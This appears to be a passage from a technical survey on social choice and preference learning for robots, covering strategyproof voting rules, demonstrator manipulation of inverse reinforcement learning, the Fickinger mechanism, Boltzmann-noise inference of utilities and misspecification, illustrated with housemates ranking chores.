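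The drawback is that the harmonic rule sometimes picks options that nobody wants. If everyone in a household ranks gardening last of three chores, the rule still picks it 26% of the time. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that such picks are hard to avoid. Suppose a strategyproof rule based on rankings never picks an option if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Then the rule must draw a person, with fixed probabilities, and pick that person's favorite option. With equal probabilities, this is random dictatorship, whose worst-case loss with many people is greater than that of a blind draw among the options.

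Gibbard's theorem assumes finitely many strategies, so it does not cover rules that let people report their exact utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes strategyproof rules in general using menus. Other people's reports determine each person's menu, and the rule gives each person their favourite item from it. Describing all such rules explicitly is still an open problem, even for lotteries over a finite set of options.

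### How one demonstrator can bias the robot

Fickinger and colleagues showed in their first paper how a demonstrator could manipulate maximum-entropy IRL, a feature-matching algorithm. Their robot infers a single reward function from everyone's pooled demonstrations and then maximises it. The inferred reward function reproduces the average feature totals in the demonstrations, which a demonstrator can exploit.

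Suppose one feature is the number of steps the robot spends in the kitchen. Ruth wants 20 steps out of 40, and Ines demonstrates 10. If Ruth demonstrates the 20 she wants, the average is 15, but she can raise it to 20 by demonstrating 30. With N people, a person can bring the average to their ideal total by demonstrating N times that total minus the sum of the totals everyone else demonstrates. If that is impossible to perform, the manipulator gets as close as the environment allows.

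The experiment simulated two people on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and paths of 40 steps. The second person's weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person's weights were 1, 0 and 0, the two had similar interests, and the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person's weights were 0, 0 and 1, the solver found a misleading path that served the second person better than an honest one.

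In the second paper, Fickinger and colleagues prove that a manipulator can compute the best such demonstration in polynomial time, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent manipulation. But they assume the manipulator knows the robot's algorithm and the other person's demonstration. Real housemates would have to guess both, and a demonstration that overshoots can leave the robot further from their ideal than an honest one would.

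*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method for learning from pairwise comparisons of outcomes almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, that person disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

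### Giving demonstrations real consequences

Economists often discourage manipulation by charging people for the effect of their reports on others. Fickinger and colleagues rule out payments and instead rely on the fact that a demonstration can affect the person who gives it. If Ruth has the robot clean to mislead it, she goes without a cooked dinner that evening. The researchers call a mechanism *collegial* if people get enough of their reward through their own actions.

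Fickinger and colleagues use the real-world example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from tweets in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks, without having to give anything up themselves. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

Let w be the weight a person gives to the direct consequences of a demonstration, relative to what the robot does afterwards. (The second paper calls it β, which here stands for choice precision.) The person then maximises

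w × (reward from the demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's later behaviour).

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to C, a person who takes any action other than their best one loses at least w, while the robot's response can bring them at most C. So if w is greater than C, nobody gains by misleading the robot, whatever procedure it uses. If rewards are not whole numbers, the loss is at least w times the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next-best, so w must exceed C divided by that gap. If everyone were like Ruth in household B, whose favourite is worth 0.40 and beats her second choice by 0.05, any w above 8 would be enough.

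These bounds are safe only for one-step tasks. Over a path of T steps, a favourable robot could bring a person up to T × C, and two paths can differ by less than the smallest gap between single rewards. In the second paper's gridworld, the strategic person became honest when w was above about 100, and social welfare then rose significantly.

Even a smaller weight on the demonstration reduces the incentive to be dishonest. For plurality with random tie-breaks, three voters and three options, the second paper measures the share of the triangle of possible utility functions that gives someone a reason to be dishonest. This share is one third if only the robot's later choice matters (w = 0) and one ninth if the demonstration matters equally (w = 1).

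We can derive both figures from Ruth's example. She can benefit from dishonesty only when the other two people show her second and third choices. An honest demonstration then gives her w × u₁ + 1/3, where u₁ is her utility for her favourite, and showing her second choice gives her (w + 1) × u₂, where u₂ is her utility for that choice. In each of the six small triangles that make up the larger triangle, a person does better by being dishonest in a sliver next to the line where the two best options are equal. The sliver takes up 1/(3 + 6w) of the small triangle. At w = 0, Ruth in household B is inside it, because dishonesty gives her 0.35 and honesty 1/3. At w = 1 she is outside it, because dishonesty gives her 0.70 and honesty 0.73. The sliver narrows as w grows but never disappears, because someone whose two best options are nearly equal loses almost nothing by giving a misleading demonstration.

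In the first paper, each person demonstrates for T turns before the robot acts once. The more turns there are, the more a person loses by misleading the robot on a given share of them. Ruth loses at least 0.05 on every misleading turn, and the robot's final choice is worth at most 0.40 to her. If she had more than 80 turns and misled the robot on over a tenth of them, she would lose more than she could gain. Fickinger and colleagues point out that fewer turns are enough if the robot goes by each person's most frequent choice. Ruth would then have to mislead it on at least half of her turns to fool it, so honesty would be her best strategy with more than 16 turns.

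This approach guarantees honesty only if people make the decisions for much longer than the robot does, but a robot usually acts for much longer than it learns. If the housemates' robot were going to follow its final choice for a year instead of one evening, the 16 turns would become 5,840.

A recent model suggests that this worst case is often too pessimistic. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who pays people to choose greener transport and offers more to those who seem more reluctant. Someone who likes cycling could get a higher payment by behaving like a driver, but only by repeatedly travelling in a way they enjoy less. The harder it is to tell types of traveller apart from their choices, the less a person can gain by imitating another type. In simulations based on travel choices in London, people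 lost more than they gained by imitating another type. When people could simply declare their type, they gained by lying. The model has one traveller and one regulator, so it leaves out conflicts between people, and its bound on the gain from imitation loosens as the number of past choices grows.

These remedies protect the honesty of a person's best action. They do not give the robot any information about the rest of the ranking.

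### Collecting a ranking one action at a time

To learn the rest of each person's ranking, Fickinger and colleagues let the robot decide which of people's choices take effect. Algorithm 1 in their second paper gives the procedure.

1. In each round, every person takes one turn and chooses an option.
2. If the person has not chosen that option before, the robot carries it out and adds 1/t to the option's score, where t is the number of the round. If the person has chosen it before, the robot does nothing and the score stays the same.
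3. When everyone has had a turn, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and picks one of the M options uniformly at random.
4. If M rounds pass without such a stop, the robot picks an option with probability proportional to its score.

Suppose people work down their rankings from first to last, so that each person's k-th choice earns 1/k points. The robot continues after each round with probability 2^(−1/M), so it completes all M rounds with probability (2^(−1/M))^M = 1/2. It therefore draws an option by score half the time and uniformly the other half, which is exactly the harmonic rule.

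The first paper gives the probability of a random pick as 2^(−1/M), but this is the probability of continuing. With three options (M = 3), the printed formula would make the robot stop after each round with probability 79% and reach the score-based draw less than 1% of the time.

A single coin toss at the end would give the same final lottery. Spreading the chance over the rounds shortens the procedure to about 0.72 × M rounds on average when there are many options, and gives people another reason to choose their favourites early.

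### Why honest order pays, except at the end

Suppose Ruth's utilities are 0.6 for cooking, 0.4 for cleaning and 0 for gardening, as in the compromise household. The robot will do each chore for her only once, so she has to choose an order.

Fickinger and colleagues assume that people are impatient. If a person values cooking at 0.6 and cleaning at 0.4, and each round of delay multiplies a benefit by 0.9, then cooking first and cleaning second is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96 to her, while the opposite order is worth 0.94. Even a perfectly patient person should start with her favourite, because there is a 21% chance that the robot will stop before the second round.

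The final draw gives Ruth the same incentive. If she swapped her first two choices, she would move half a point from cooking to cleaning. Provided the others have handed out all their points, this would make her favourite less likely and her second choice more likely by the same amount. The immediate and later benefits both favour an honest ranking, so it doesn't matter how Ruth weighs one against the other or how long the robot will act on its final choice. This improves on relying on immediate losses to discourage dishonest demonstrations, which works only if those losses outweigh the later benefit of dishonesty.

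The algorithm as printed does not always give people a reason to reveal their full rankings, because repeating an earlier choice in the last round can benefit them. In that round, Ruth has only gardening left to choose, which is worth nothing to her. Choosing it would give it 1/3 of a point. If she chooses cooking again, the robot does nothing, and gardening gets no point from her. If Ines chooses honestly, this raises the value of the score-based draw to Ruth from 0.327 to 0.36.

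A person gains from skipping an option only when it is nearly worthless to them, since they give up the benefit of having the robot carry it out. A simple fix is to disable the options a person has already chosen. Everyone then gives out the same total number of points, and no one needs a turn for the last option, because the robot can infer it.

The argument also takes the other people's choices as given. If Ines watched Ruth's choices and threatened to punish her for an honest one, Ruth might do better by giving in. But carrying out the threat would hurt Ines, because choosing in her own honest order is best for her too in the remaining rounds.

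### Ruth and Ines use the procedure

In the compromise household, Ruth ranks the tasks cook, clean, garden, and Ines ranks them in reverse. If both choose honestly and the robot does not stop early, the scores change as follows.

| Round | Ruth | Ines | Points per choice | Cook | Clean | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cook | Garden | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Clean | Clean | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
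| 3 | Garden | Cook | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

The score-based draw picks cleaning with probability 1/(11/3), or 27%. Averaging this with the uniform draw gives 30%. Cleaning is the best chore for the two of them, but a robot that ignored them and chose uniformly would pick it more often, 33% of the time.

Under the mechanism of Fickinger and colleagues, expected total welfare is 0.66, compared with 0.80 for cleaning, so the ratio is 1.21. The blind draw's ratio is 1.20, so the mechanism does slightly worse than no information in the example they give to show why a robot needs to know more than people's favourites. If both people skip their worst chore in the last round, all three scores are equal, and the ratio improves to 1.20.

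The mechanism does better when the same rankings come from people who care mostly about their favourites. If Ruth and Ines value their favourite at 0.9 and cleaning at 0.1, the ratio is 1.31, compared with 1.35 for the blind draw.

The earlier bound for the harmonic rule improves on the blind draw's only from 15 options on, but we can tighten it by counting both halves of the lottery at once. Let W be the best option's welfare and H the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The best option's score is at least W, so expected welfare is at least half of W²/(N × H) + N/M. A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so expected welfare is at least W/√(M × H). The best option's welfare is therefore at most √(M × H) times the expected welfare. This factor is 2.3 for three options, 23 for a hundred and 313 for ten thousand, and it is below M, the blind draw's factor, whenever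 there are at least two options.

### What the procedure costs

The procedure takes up to M rounds, where M is the number of options, and each person takes one turn per round. Three housemates choosing from 100 chores could need 300 turns. With 10,000 options, they could need 30,000 turns, which would take about 82 years at one turn per evening.

If all the rounds take place, everyone has the robot carry out every option once, including the ones they like least. Average welfare over these rounds is the same as if the robot had chosen at random. This may be acceptable for chores, but not if some of the options are dangerous or cannot be undone.

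The procedure also assumes there is only one state. In a task with many steps, people would have to rank whole policies, and ten states with three actions in each give 59,049 policies. The robot must also know every option in advance, because M determines both the number of rounds and the chance of stopping. If the housemates later buy a robot that can also iron, their old scores will not show how much anyone wants it to iron.

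A small group can get a better guarantee with much less effort from random dictatorship, which picks one of the N people at random and needs only that person's favourite option. Each person gets their favourite with probability at least 1/N and values it at least as much as the best option for the group, so expected welfare is at least 1/N of the maximum. The rule is also strategyproof and does not depend on normalisation.

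For three housemates and a hundred chores, random dictatorship therefore loses at most a factor of 3. The harmonic rule can lose a factor of about 11 if each housemate has a different favourite worth slightly more than 1/2 and they all share a second choice worth slightly less than 1/2. By the proved guarantees, collecting full rankings is worthwhile only when N is greater than about √(M × H), which is 23 people for a hundred options.

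### The price of strategyproofness

The stable-lottery rule guarantees a factor of order √M, slightly better than the harmonic rule's √(M log M). According to Ebadian and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues showed that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can improve on the harmonic rule's order.

The proof starts from Gibbard's theorem, which implies that symmetrical rules, those that treat all people alike and all options alike, can combine only two procedures. The first draws a person at random and picks an option from that person's ranking, with a fixed probability for each place. The second draws two options at random and compares their support. The proof can set the second aside because it gives any particular option a chance of at most 2/M of being chosen.

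For each place r near the top of the ranking, Bhaskar and colleagues construct a population to test whether the rule gives that place enough probability. A minority of people value their top r options equally and rank the best option for the group in place r. Everyone else is indifferent and ranks it last. To beat a factor of √(M log M)/8, the rule must pick people's r-th choice with a probability of at least 8/(r × log M). It must do so for every such r at once, because its probabilities cannot depend on which population it faces. But these probabilities would add up to at least 2, which is impossible. So any rule that aims for a factor of the best order must use probabilities that fall roughly as 1/r, as the harmonic rule does.

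Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that truthfulness comes "nearly for free". In practice, the gap is even smaller than it looks, because the bound √(M log M)/8 is higher than √M/2, the limit for all rules based on rankings, only when M, the number of options, is more than about nine million.

Strategyproofness also limits the use of reported utilities. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with two options, a strategyproof rule cannot use the strength of people's preferences at all, even if people report their exact utilities. If a slight preference and a strong one led to different outcomes, everyone would report whichever helped their side more.

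Kleine Buening and colleagues found a larger loss of welfare in their setting, where people's utilities need not add up to 1. No strategyproof method there can guarantee more than 1/N of the best possible welfare, and random dictatorship guarantees that share when utilities are not negative.

### Stopping after √M rounds

The robot could run only √M rounds instead of M, because the top √M places of each ranking are enough for the best order of guarantee. It would stop after each round with probability 1 − 2^(−1/√M), so that the uniform draw still happens half the time. Options that a person never reaches get no points from that person. People still do best by choosing in their true order of preference, as long as the robot switches off options already chosen, because earlier choices earn more points.

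An option below a person's top √M places is worth less than 1/√M to them, so the best option's score is still at least W − N/√M. But each person now hands out fewer points in total, so each remaining point counts for more. With both changes, the calculation that gave √(M × H) yields the following guarantees.

| Options | Rounds | Proved factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 313 |
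| 10,000 | 100 | 292 |

With 10,000 options, the robot needs only 1% of the rounds to get a slightly better guarantee. Three housemates would need at most 300 turns instead of 30,000, and none of them would have to act out the 9,900 options they like least.

Under unit-range normalisation, the robot can stop even sooner. Ebadian and colleagues describe a strategyproof rule by Lee that picks a uniformly random option half the time. Otherwise, it picks a random person and then a random option from that person's top M^(1/3). Its distortion is of order M^(2/3), the best a strategyproof rule can achieve with unit-range utilities. For 10,000 options, the robot needs only each person's top 22 or so, and their order does not matter.

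## Do imperfect choices reveal more than perfect ones?

The theorem by Fickinger and colleagues on linear regret with several people applies only in the limit of infinite β, where people always choose their best action. At any finite β, people sometimes make mistakes, and a robot that watches them for long enough can learn more than which action each person likes best.

### Utilities from the frequency of mistakes

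Researchers call the usual model of noisy choice the *Boltzmann model*. In full, the probability that a person picks option a is

p(a) = exp(βu(a)) / [exp(βu(1)) + … + exp(βu(M))].

The denominator is the same for every option, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. Taking logarithms then gives

ln(p(a) / p(b)) / β = u(a) − u(b).

If the robot knows β, it can calculate the gap between any two of Ruth's utilities from how often she picks each chore. Because her utilities add up to 1, the gaps determine all of them.

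Suppose Ruth's utilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, as in the compromise household, and β is 5. In the long run she picks cooking 70.5% of the time, cleaning 25.9% and gardening 3.5%. The natural logarithm of 70.5/25.9 is 1, and dividing by 5 gives 0.2, the gap between her utilities for cooking and cleaning. In the same way, 25.9/3.5 gives a gap of 0.4 between cleaning and gardening. The only three numbers with these gaps that add up to 1 are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

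| | Cook (0.6) | Clean (0.4) | Garden (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 42.2% | 34.6% | 23.2% |
| β = 5 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| β = 20 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| β = 50 | over 99.99% | 0.0045% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

At β = 50, Ruth picks cleaning about once in 22,000 choices, so at one choice per evening the robot would wait about 60 years on average to see it. An unbroken run of cooking is still slightly informative, because Ruth would probably have picked a close second choice at least once during the run. After 1,000 such evenings, the robot could be fairly confident that cooking beats every other chore by at least 0.12. If β were 5,000, it could infer a gap of only about 0.001 or more from the same run, and if Ruth chose perfectly, it could infer no minimum gap.

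Choices that are too random are also uninformative, since at β = 0 Ruth's utilities don't affect her choices. With two options and n observed choices, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 1 / (β√(n × p × (1 − p))), where p is the probability of picking the better option. For a given gap, this error is smallest when p is about 92%. With Ruth's three chores and β = 5, the estimated gap between cooking and cleaning would typically be off by about 0.05 after 100 evenings and by 0.015 after 1,000.

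The robot can now tell apart the two households that looked identical when people chose perfectly. At β = 5, Ruth picks cleaning 25.9% of the time in the compromise household but only 0.7% of the time in the all-or-nothing household. Over ten evenings, the probability that she picks it at least once is 95% in the first household and 6% in the second.

Regret therefore need not grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. The robot can hand over control for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commit to the option with the highest estimated welfare. Its estimation errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of choices it has seen, so they are of order T^(−1/3). Over the remaining rounds, the total loss is at most of order T × T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3). The constant multiplying T^(2/3) grows very quickly with β, because mistakes become rarer and the robot has to wait longer to see them.

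### How much information mistakes can carry

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that Boltzmann choice can be far more informative than perfect choice. In their example, one action is worth nothing and the other is worth a whole number from 1 to K, with each number equally likely. A perfect chooser always takes the second action, so its choices reveal nothing about that action's value. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × value)). This probability is different for every value, so knowing it exactly identifies the value and provides all log₂(K) bits of information. Measuring the probability precisely enough may take very many choices.

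They found that other kinds of mistake can help too. In one simulation, a driver merges between two slower cars, and the robot has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed, which takes 2 bits of information. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the behaviour looked much the same for all four weights and revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. In both cases, the robot knew how far ahead the driver was planning.

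People who are still finding out what they like also reveal how their other options compare with the best one. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, consider a person who tries the arms of a bandit and gradually settles on the best one. The observer sees which arms the person pulls but not the rewards. Someone who follows a sensible learning method quickly gives up on an arm that is much worse than the best, but takes many tries to rule out one that is only slightly worse. How long the person keeps trying an arm therefore indicates how much worse it is than the best.

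Guo and colleagues prove that no observer can guarantee a typical error below the order of 1/√n when estimating an arm's value, where n is the expected number of times the person tries that arm. They give estimators that reach this limit for two standard learning methods. A person who learns efficiently tries bad arms less often, so their choices reveal less about those arms. The observer also has to know the learning method in detail. If the person tries arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one, the timing of their choices reveals nothing about the gaps between the arms' values.

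### Voting in proportion to utility

Caragiannis and Procaccia proposed a related idea in 2010. Each voter picks an option at random, with probability equal to the voter's utility for it, instead of always voting for their favourite. An option's expected number of votes then equals its social welfare, so in a large enough group plurality voting usually picks an option that is best or close to it.

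Suppose a town has 1,000 people, half with Ruth's utilities from the compromise household and half with Ines's. If everyone votes for their favourite, cooking and gardening get 500 votes each and cleaning gets none. With random votes, the expected totals are 300 for cooking, 400 for cleaning and 300 for gardening. Chance moves these totals by only a few dozen votes, so cleaning almost certainly wins.

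Each vote still names one option and takes log₂(M) bits. Mandal and colleagues showed that votes with so few bits are no better than a blind draw, up to a constant factor, but their result assumes that a person's utilities determine their answer. That assumption does not hold here, because two people with the same utilities may give different answers. The proportion of people choosing each option carries information that a single answer lacks.

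Caragiannis and Procaccia prove that the distortion of this method is at most 1/(1 − ε), where ε = 4√(M × ln N / N), whenever ε is below 1. For ten options, the bound is 1.62 with 10,000 voters and 1.05 with a million, whereas plurality with honest favourites can have a distortion of 51. They also prove that if utilities determine votes, the distortion is at least of order M², however voters choose whom to vote for. Small groups benefit less from random voting, since with one or two voters the distortion is at least of order M for any random method. Three housemates could make up for this by each voting many times, since a thousand votes from each give the same expected proportions as a thousand identical households voting once.

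The method requires voters to follow instructions. Caragiannis and Procaccia designed it for cooperative software agents, such as rovers on Mars. Ruth would do better for herself by voting for cooking every time.

### One anonymous choice per person

Boltzmann choices do not have this convenient property, because the probability of picking an option is not proportional to its utility. A robot that sees one choice from each of many strangers cannot simply treat the shares as welfare. Consider two towns that choose between cooking and cleaning, both with β = 5:

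- In the first town, everyone values cooking at 0.52 and cleaning at 0.48. About 55% of people pick cooking, which is the better option.
- In the second, two thirds of people value cooking at 0.65 and cleaning at 0.35, and the rest value only cleaning. About 55% again pick cooking, but average welfare is 0.43 for cooking and 0.57 for cleaning.

If the robot could watch the same people repeatedly, it would soon learn which town it was in. In the first town, everyone would choose the two options almost equally often, while in the second, a third of people would pick cleaning nearly every time. Anonymous data mix the randomness in each person's choices with differences between people. Economists face the same problem when they explain why choices look random. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) warns that pooling data across people can hide differences in preference, which researchers may then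 mistake for difficulty in comparing the options.

### Why noise helps rules that compare options in pairs

One noisy ranking per person can support a much better guarantee than one perfect ranking. Alipour and Goyal studied this in February 2026, using a model in which each person builds a ranking by making a Boltzmann choice from all the options, then another from those that remain, and so on. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 but need not add up to 1, and the number of voters is very large.

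The choice of voting rule then matters a great deal. Plurality's distortion is at least about half of e^β or M, whichever is smaller. Following a random person's favourite has a distortion of order M for any fixed β. But for Borda and Copeland, the distortion is at most

β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 5.1 for β = 5 and 10.0 for β = 10, however many options there are. Both rules use the outcomes of comparisons between pairs of options, whereas the first two use only people's top choices.

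Plurality does badly because similar options split the vote. Suppose there are 100 options and β = 10. 1.1% of people value option x at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values x at 0 and the other 99 options at 1. Almost all of x's supporters vote for it, so it gets about 1.1% of the votes. The other options share the remaining 98.9%, which gives each just under 1%. Plurality therefore elects x, even though any other option would produce about 90 times as much welfare. Head to head, x loses to each of the others by 98.9% to 1.1%, so neither Borda nor Copeland would elect it.

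Following a random person's favourite does badly for a different reason: when β is large, it still tends to miss a shared second choice.

Noise also lets a majority vote reflect how strongly people feel. At β = 5, someone who values cooking more than cleaning by 0.02 picks it 52.5% of the time, which is 2.5 percentage points above an even split. Someone who values cleaning more by 1 picks it 99.3% of the time, or 49.3 points above. It therefore takes about 20 people with the slight preference to balance one with the strong preference, whereas one would be enough if everyone chose perfectly.

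We can turn this into a bound. Suppose a majority of a large group picks x over z, although z has higher welfare.

1. For a person who prefers x, the probability of picking it exceeds one half by at most β/4 times the gap in utility, because the probability curve is never steeper than that. The gap is at most the person's utility for x. Added up over all these people, the excess is at most (β/4) × W(x).
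2. For a person who prefers z, the excess in its favour is at least s times the gap, where s = (1 − e^(−β)) / (2(1 + e^(−β))), because the curve bends downwards and reaches s + 1/2 at a gap of 1. These people's gaps add up to at least W(z) − W(x).
3. Since x wins, the first excess is at least as large as the second. So W(z) is at most 1 + β/(4s) times W(x).

For β = 5, the factor is 3.5. Alipour and Goyal use a slightly tighter result without the 1. Copeland's winner either beats the best option directly or beats another option that beats the best one. They show that the extra step in the second case at most doubles the factor.

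With Boltzmann choices and a large group, Borda and Copeland can no longer elect a worthless option that everyone ranks second. Someone who finds two options worthless is equally likely to put either one ahead of the other, so a worthless option cannot reliably take second place. As β grows and choices become less random, a tiny difference in utility is enough to put one option consistently ahead, and this guarantee disappears. Alipour and Goyal prove that Copeland's worst case grows in proportion to β.

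The bounds for Borda and Copeland also hold for unit-sum utilities, which are a special case. The plurality example does not apply to them, because most people in it give 99 options the full value of 1. Alipour and Goyal also acknowledge a mismatch between the model, in which people compare options by the difference in utility, and distortion, which is a ratio. At β = 5, a person who values two options at 0.10 and 0.01 picks the worse one 39% of the time, although it is worth only a tenth as much to them.

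### When β is unknown

Recovering utilities from mistakes requires knowing β. Suppose Ruth's β is 5 but the robot assumes it is 10. Every gap it calculates is then half the true size, so it estimates her utilities as 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17 instead of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. These estimates add up to 1 (apart from rounding) and fit her choices perfectly. The same is true of the estimates for any other β above 5, while a β below 5 would make the utility of gardening negative. Her choices therefore can't show whether she is precise with little at stake or imprecise with a lot at stake, which *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) calls a "multiplicative scale ambiguity".

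Skalse and Abate prove that, for one person, a wrong β does not change the inferred order of policies. It also does no harm for a group if everyone has the same β, because the error scales everyone's gaps by the same factor and leaves the order of the totals unchanged.

The error does matter when β differs between people, because a robot that assumes the same β for everyone in effect gives more weight to people who choose more carefully. In household A, cooking has a total utility of 1.30 and cleaning 1.10. Ruth prefers cooking to cleaning by 0.5 and Omar by 0.2, while Ines prefers cleaning by 0.5. Suppose β is 4 for Ruth and Omar and 6 for Ines, and the robot assumes 5 for everyone. It estimates that Ruth and Omar prefer cooking by 0.40 and 0.16, and that Ines prefers cleaning by 0.60, so it cleans, which is worse for the group.

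It is easier to estimate a separate β for each person when the items being compared have the same values for everyone. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does this for crowdworkers in that setting, where a worker who often disagrees with the rest is probably unreliable. Housemates, however, may disagree because their tastes differ.

Known payments can also set the scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes choices between outcomes that come with different payments. The more an extra euro affects what someone picks, the higher their β per euro. The robot can then express their other preferences in euros, but it still has to decide whether a euro is worth the same to everyone.

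### When mistakes are not random in the assumed way

Real mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann model, and small departures from it matter most when people choose almost perfectly. Suppose Ruth's β is 50, but on 1% of evenings she is distracted and presses a button at random. She picks cleaning and gardening about once in 300 evenings each. A robot that knows her β but not about the distraction would estimate her utilities as 0.41 for cooking and 0.295 for each of the other chores. If Ines is distracted just as often, the robot estimates total utilities of about 0.70 for cooking, 0.59 for cleaning and 0.70 for gardening, so it misses the compromise. At β = 5, the same distraction would change each estimated utility gap by less than 0.02.

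Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. But the error they construct affects exactly the actions the robot happened to observe, and they consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

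Under a further condition, they prove that the expected squared error in the estimated reward is at most 2/c times the error in the model of behaviour. Here c measures how sharply the likelihood of the observed choices falls as the estimate moves away from the best fit. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, it is β² × p × (1 − p), which tends to 0 as choice becomes perfect, so the bound is loosest for people who rarely make mistakes.

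Systematic errors can do more damage. In simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a robot that treated a short-sighted person as a Boltzmann chooser could end up with worse beliefs than if it had learned nothing. The person chose a nearby reward because they had not looked far enough ahead to see another, and the robot inferred that they valued the nearby one more. In many cases, it helped a lot if the robot knew what kind of mistake the person was making, even when it was wrong about the size of the mistake. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models, even a small error in how much the person is assumed to discount the future can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

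The robot may also be wrong about which options a person had. If Ruth cleans because there is no food in the house, a robot that thinks she could have cooked will count this as evidence that she prefers cleaning to cooking. In the most extreme case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

Without any assumption about the noise, choice frequencies do not even reveal which of two options a person prefers. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains why. Suppose that on 80% of evenings Ruth values cooking 0.1 more than cleaning and picks cooking, and on the other 20% she values cleaning 0.9 more and picks cleaning. A Boltzmann model would infer that she prefers cooking, although cleaning is worth 0.1 more to her on average.

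*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each human judgement is to reflect a known bias, such as persisting with a project because of money already spent. It then gives the suspicious judgements a lower β, so that they have less influence on the inferred reward. Models trained this way preferred unbiased answers more often, even when three quarters of the training judgements were biased. The researchers could label the answers to their test questions as right or biased, but no such labels exist for how much Ruth should like gardening.

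Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's preferences. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who always cooks may love cooking and plan well, or hate cooking and reliably do what they hate. Watching the same person in other situations may not help, because a different planner may explain those choices too.

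A similar reversal occurs in the Boltzmann model if β can be negative. Ruth's choice frequencies fit utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 with β = 5, and fit utilities of about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.67 equally well with β = −5. In the second case, gardening is her favourite and she tends to pick what she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost no complexity. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot derive from observation. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions. Requiring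 β to be positive is one such assumption, and it is enough to rule out the version of Ruth who prefers gardening.

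## Which observations reveal how strongly people prefer things?

If a person never makes mistakes, the robot can't use how often they make each mistake to calculate the gaps between utilities. It can still learn more than which option they like best by changing the available options.

The simplest change is to remove options. Once Ruth has set the robot to cook, it disables cooking and lets her choose again from the rest. (The mechanism of Fickinger and colleagues also changes the menu, and adds reasons to choose honestly.) With M options, M − 1 choices reveal her whole ranking, because only one option is then left. After that, further menus of single chores reveal nothing new, because a perfect chooser always takes the highest-ranked option, which the robot can already predict.

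Economists have studied a richer version, in which a person divides a budget between goods while the prices change. Krishnamurthy presents the central result, Afriat's theorem. Suppose Ruth buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a second, buys the second when she could have afforded a third, and so on. Her purchases fit some utility function that increases with every good exactly when no such chain ends with her buying a bundle that cost more than the first bundle would have at the same prices. The theorem also supplies a function that fits, but any increasing transformation of it fits too. Her purchases can therefore show how much of one good she would give up for another, but not how much she cares about either.

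### Packages and delays

Choices from a menu reveal more when the options are combinations whose values add up. Suppose the robot offers Ruth two plans for the next two evenings: cook on one and garden on the other, or clean on both. In household A, she takes the mixed plan because it is worth 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 to her, while two evenings of cleaning are worth 0.40. In household B, she chooses the cleaning, which is worth 0.70 to her, over the mixed plan, which is worth 0.65. This one choice distinguishes the two households even though she ranks the chores in the same order in both. It also distinguishes the compromise household, where she would choose the cleaning (0.8 against 0.6), from the all-or-nothing household, where she would choose the mixed plan (1 against 0).

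This works only if a second evening of cleaning is as welcome as the first. Models of multi-step tasks include this assumption because they define the value of a path as the discounted sum of its rewards. The assumption is why changing the environment can reveal how strongly a person prefers something, while removing options from a menu cannot.

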